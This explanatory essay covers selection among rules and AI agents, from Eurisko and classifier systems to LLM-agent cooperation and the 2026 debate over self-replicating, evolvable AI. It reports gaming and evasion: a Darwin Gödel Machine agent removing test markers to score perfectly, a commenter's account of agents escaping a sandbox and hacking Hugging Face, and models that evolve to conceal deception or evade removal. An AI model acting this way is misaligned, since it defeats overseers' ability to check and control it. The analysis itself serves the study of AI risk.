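Eurisko could remove some bad rules without help. It once replaced an AND in the conditions of a heuristic, H12, with an OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change, including one against making that replacement in any heuristic's conditions. It followed each new rule only some of the time, recorded the results and eventually kept two permanently. This resembles the evolution of a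 suppressor, but it depended on the altered rule performing badly. H59 had almost the highest score possible, so a search for low scores was unlikely to catch it.

### Selecting single rules or whole sets of rules

A learning classifier system is a set of if-then rules that a program improves by testing, copying and mutating them. In the Michigan approach, which John Holland developed at the University of Michigan, the program scores and copies individual rules. In the Pittsburgh approach, which goes back to Stephen Smith's 1980 doctoral work at the University of Pittsburgh, it scores and copies whole sets of rules.

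Suppose three rules must act in turn, and the system earns 100 points when the third has acted. If the program credits only the rule that acts last, the first two score nothing, and the program will eventually delete them. The third rule will then have no way to earn points.

Holland's solution, the bucket brigade, makes each rule pass part of its strength to the rule that acted before it. In a simple version with three rules, each rule starts with zero strength and gives up a tenth of its strength each time it acts.

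| Trials | Strength of first rule | Strength of second rule | Strength of third rule | First rule's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 264 | 651 | 7% |
| 50 | 888 | 966 | 995 | 31% |

All three rules approach a strength of 1,000 in the long run. But if the program starts copying rules after ten trials, in proportion to their strength, the third rule gets about nine times as many copies as the first. These copies may then push out the first rule, although the third can't earn anything without it. Waiting longer reduces this danger, but the rules still compete for space with the partners they depend on, and the problem gets worse with longer chains.

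Stewart Wilson's XCS, a classifier system from 1995, changes how rules are scored and which rules they compete with. A rule scores well if it accurately predicts the payoff that follows it, even if that payoff is small, and it competes for copying mainly with rules that apply in the same situation. The first and third rules in the example apply in different situations, so neither gains much by displacing the other. XCS still selects individual rules, but it removes much of the conflict between them.

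The Pittsburgh approach removes the conflict more directly. A set that contains all three rules scores 100 points, a set that lacks one scores zero, and the program copies every rule in a successful set equally often. The within-group term is then zero, as it is for the cells of a clone. But a useless fourth rule in a successful set gets copied as often as the other three, because the score doesn't show which rules contributed to it. Testing also takes longer, because a population of a hundred rule sets needs a hundred full tests, while a hundred rules that work together in one system need only one.

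Cheating can return if the sets exchange rules when they reproduce. Suppose each offspring receives a random half of each parent's rules. A rule that tended to duplicate itself within a set would then reach more offspring than other rules, as a transposon does.

### Sharing reward among learning agents

Learning agents can change their behaviour during their lifetime, so designers can influence cooperation through the reward as well as through copying. Suppose an agent in a team of five can give up 1 unit of payoff to produce 3 units, which all five share equally. The contributor gets back 0.6, so its own payoff falls by 0.4. The team's mean payoff rises by (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4.

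Let the agent's reward be (1 − *a*) times its own payoff plus *a* times the team mean. Contributing then changes its reward by

−0.4(1 − *a*) + 0.4*a* = 0.8*a* − 0.4,

which is positive if *a* is greater than 0.5.

Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold. When *a* is 0.5, the reward gives a weight of 0.6 to the agent's own payoff and 0.1 to each teammate's, so a teammate counts one-sixth as much. Contributing lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.4 and raises its four teammates' payoffs by 2.4 in total, so the rule favors contributing only when *r* is above 0.4/2.4, which is also one-sixth. When *a* is 1, everyone's payoff counts equally, as if the agents were clones. A designer can set *a* directly, whereas relatedness in animals depends on ancestry.

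With *n* agents and the same cost and return, *a* must be greater than (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.96 for a team of fifty. Setting *a* to 1 would reward only the team's success, but agents in large teams would then have trouble learning what their own actions do. If every other agent contributed at random half of the time, an agent would need about 16 trials in a team of five to detect the benefit of contributing (a difference of two standard errors), and about 196 in a team of fifty.

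Sharing reward during training also isn't enough to suppress agents' separate interests if developers later copy agents by their individual payoffs. If all five agents contribute, each gets 2. If only four contribute, they get 1.4 each and the non-contributor gets 2.4. A developer who always copied the highest earner would spread the behaviour that lowers the team's total, as a farmer may do by breeding from the best individual hens.

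Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied learning and copying together in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*. Their agents played two games that set individual gain against the group's. In one, apples grew back only if players left enough of them unpicked. In the other, apples grew only if someone spent time cleaning a river. Part of each agent's reward came from a small neural network that evolved over many rounds. When the researchers grouped agents at random and selected each reward network by its own agent's score, the groups did poorly. Groups did much better when their players shared one reward network, selected by the group's success, even though the agents' other networks were still selected individually. The experiment suggests that selection for the success of the whole doesn't have to act on every part, as long as it acts on one that shapes what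 the others learn.

### Groups of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can also pass on strategies as text, without any change to the model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had groups of such agents play a donor game, in which one agent could give up some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents could see how their current partner had recently behaved. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after seeing those of the survivors.

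Selection acted on individual payoffs, and an agent that gave nothing always kept more in that round. Giving could benefit an agent only if a good record led others to give it more later. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with higher average resources than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could also spend resources to reduce another agent's, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two models did not benefit. So the same selection rules and policing can produce different results with different models. The three models are now several generations old, and outcomes varied between runs, so the ranking is less informative than the experiment's design.

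### Could AI that copies itself evolve against its makers' interests?

Eurisko's rules multiplied only inside a program that Lenat could stop and edit. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS about AI that might evolve more freely. Their definition, as given in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

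Tierra, a program that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, is a small ecosystem of this kind. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody scored them. Ray wrote the first of these short programs, which had 80 instructions. Its descendants included parasites with only 45, which had lost the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites.

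The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to current AI development. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests that version on programming tasks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are gradually becoming more like an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees, pointing out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, which largely determine which agents produce offspring.

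Boudry is right that this is breeding, but a score chosen by people can still reward the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues report that when they used the system to reduce false claims about tool use, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect them. Like H59, this agent was under human selection throughout.

#### The case for concern

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release about the PNAS paper, gives several reasons why evolving AI could be hard to control. Breeders have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. A system could harm people without being more intelligent than they are, since even the rabies virus can manipulate mammals. An efficient self-copying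 system would sooner or later divert resources that people need. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve its own design without waiting for useful mutations.

The release also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for traits that help a system escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For example, suppose ten million copies of a program are spreading across a network, and each surviving copy makes 50 new ones per round. Defenders remove 99% of the new copies, so each copy leaves an average of 0.5. But ten of the original copies are a harder-to-detect variant. Defenders remove only 90% of the variant's new copies, so each copy of it leaves an average of five.

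| Round | Ordinary copies | Variant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10,000,000 | 10 | about 10,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,250,000 | 1,250 | 1,251,250 |
| 6 | 156,250 | 156,250 | 312,500 |
| 8 | about 39,000 | about 3,900,000 | about 3,950,000 |

For six rounds the defence appears to work, and the total falls by 97%. The total then rises again, and nearly all the copies are of the variant.

The example supports a weaker requirement than the release's conclusion that human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". Removing just over 98% of the variant's new copies would leave each copy with fewer than one successor on average, and the variant would die out. Control can therefore be imperfect, as long as it keeps every variant that arises below an average of one successor per copy. Defenders can't know in advance what those variants will be, which is a reason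 to keep a large margin and to prevent such copying from starting at all.

#### Boudry's reply

Boudry's PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, appeared in July 2026 and condensed his earlier essay. He agrees that AI reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He mainly disagrees about how close this danger is. He regards current systems as thoroughly domesticated because companies, regulators and customers all favour AI that is helpful and obedient.

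Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that nobody centrally controls models that anyone can copy and modify. Even if the original developer selected for docility, different users may select for virality, the ability to evade filters or offensive capability. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, as in the history of dogs and crops. Such selection may produce harmful AI, but he attributes the harm to the intentions of the people who select it. He adds that the breeders' differing preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type.

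This answer counts against the claim that present selection is blind, but it is less reassuring about the results. Someone who selects software that evades filters may spread copies that they also find hard to remove. Breeders control a trait only if they can see it and can stop the animals that have it from reproducing.

Boudry also argues that greater ability doesn't bring a drive for dominance. His example is chess programs, which have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He thinks such a drive would have to be programmed or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example tells us little about agents that can write code and copy files, because a program that can only choose moves has no opportunity to resist control. H59 came to exploit its score without thousands of generations or blind selection, although taking credit is a much narrower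 behaviour than seeking dominance.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* extends the argument to deception. In biology, a deceptive trait spreads because it helps its bearer survive or reproduce. Boudry says this doesn't apply to a deployed language model, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Yet his earlier essay says that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive and select against the behaviour in later releases. If so, deception does affect which models have successors, and the effect depends on whether developers notice the deception.

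Suppose a developer has equal numbers of two kinds of deceptive model, and tests catch 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. After the developer discards the models that were caught, nine out of ten of the remaining deceptive models are the kind that is harder to detect. The total number of deceptive models has fallen by half, so Boudry's conclusion that selection now acts against deception may still be true of the total. But the selection also favours concealment among the deceptive models that remain.

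Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry responds that precaution can also do harm, citing countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots although COVID itself caused far more of them. This is a good objection to precaution as a general rule, but it has less force against the one measure both sides support, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because the benefits of releasing them are much less obvious than those of a vaccine.

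They also disagree about what would happen after a release. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But even if most parasites are mild, a particular one may not be, as the contagious cancers of Tasmanian devils and the Cape honeybee clone show.

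In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter on the paper, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until someone defines measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the evolvability of the whole system around a model, as well as the model's capabilities. One obvious measure would be the average number of surviving copies that each copy leaves. Regulators would also need to know whether copies inherit differences that affect this number, because a system can spread without evolving.

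A commenter on Boudry's second essay describes agents driven by OpenAI models breaking out of a sandbox, or isolated computing environment, and hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter regards the agents' use of many short-lived sandboxes as a replication strategy. The agents may have increased the number of places where they ran, but by these criteria the description is incomplete because it gives no evidence of heritable differences that made some lineages multiply faster than others. Copies of one model with the same parameters resemble a clone, and differences in their instructions or experience matter to selection only if later copies inherit them.

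### Humans and AI as parts of one whole

Humans and AI might also become parts of a larger unit that reproduces. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes three ways this could begin. AI systems that don't reproduce, such as today's language models, could become so important to human life that people's reproductive success depends on working with them. Self-copying AI lineages could form partnerships with humans, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host cells. Or children could reliably inherit AI systems shaped by their parents' use.

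Only the second and third routes lead to composites that reproduce. Rainey considers inheritance by children the clearest candidate for a transition that begins within a lineage. But whether the partners' interests would coincide depends on how strictly the AI passed from parent to child. Bacteria that a host passes only to its own offspring do well when the host does. An AI system that could also spread to other families would not depend on the success of any one family. It could also change much faster than the composite. With monthly updates and thirty-year human generations, the AI would change 360 times per human generation, and selection among versions of the AI could easily outpace selection among families.

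Businesses might reproduce sooner. Rainey suggests that if an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, people could copy it into a new setting and recruit staff around it. Competition could then favour the combinations of AI and staff that most reliably produced similar firms, and those firms might select workers who comply with the AI.

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. In it, Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author on an earlier paper, says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That stability belongs to the whole, and Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential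 but subordinate, even though they created the AI. This is still speculation, because no combination of humans and AI is known to reproduce as a unit.

### Three designs compared

| System design | What is copied | On whose score | What could police it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts scored one by one, as in Eurisko or a Michigan classifier system | Individual rules or agents | Each part's own score, which it may raise by taking credit or displacing its partners | Scoring code that the parts can't change, and tests that switch off one part at a time |
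| A team scored as a unit, as in a Pittsburgh classifier system | The whole team, including any useless members | The team's score, which may still differ from what its designers want | Limits on duplication within the team, and separate checks on the team's behaviour |
| Agents that copy themselves in an open network | Any agent that succeeds in copying itself | Nobody's, since only the number of surviving copies counts | Restrictions on copying and computer access, and removal that leaves every variant with fewer than one surviving copy on average |
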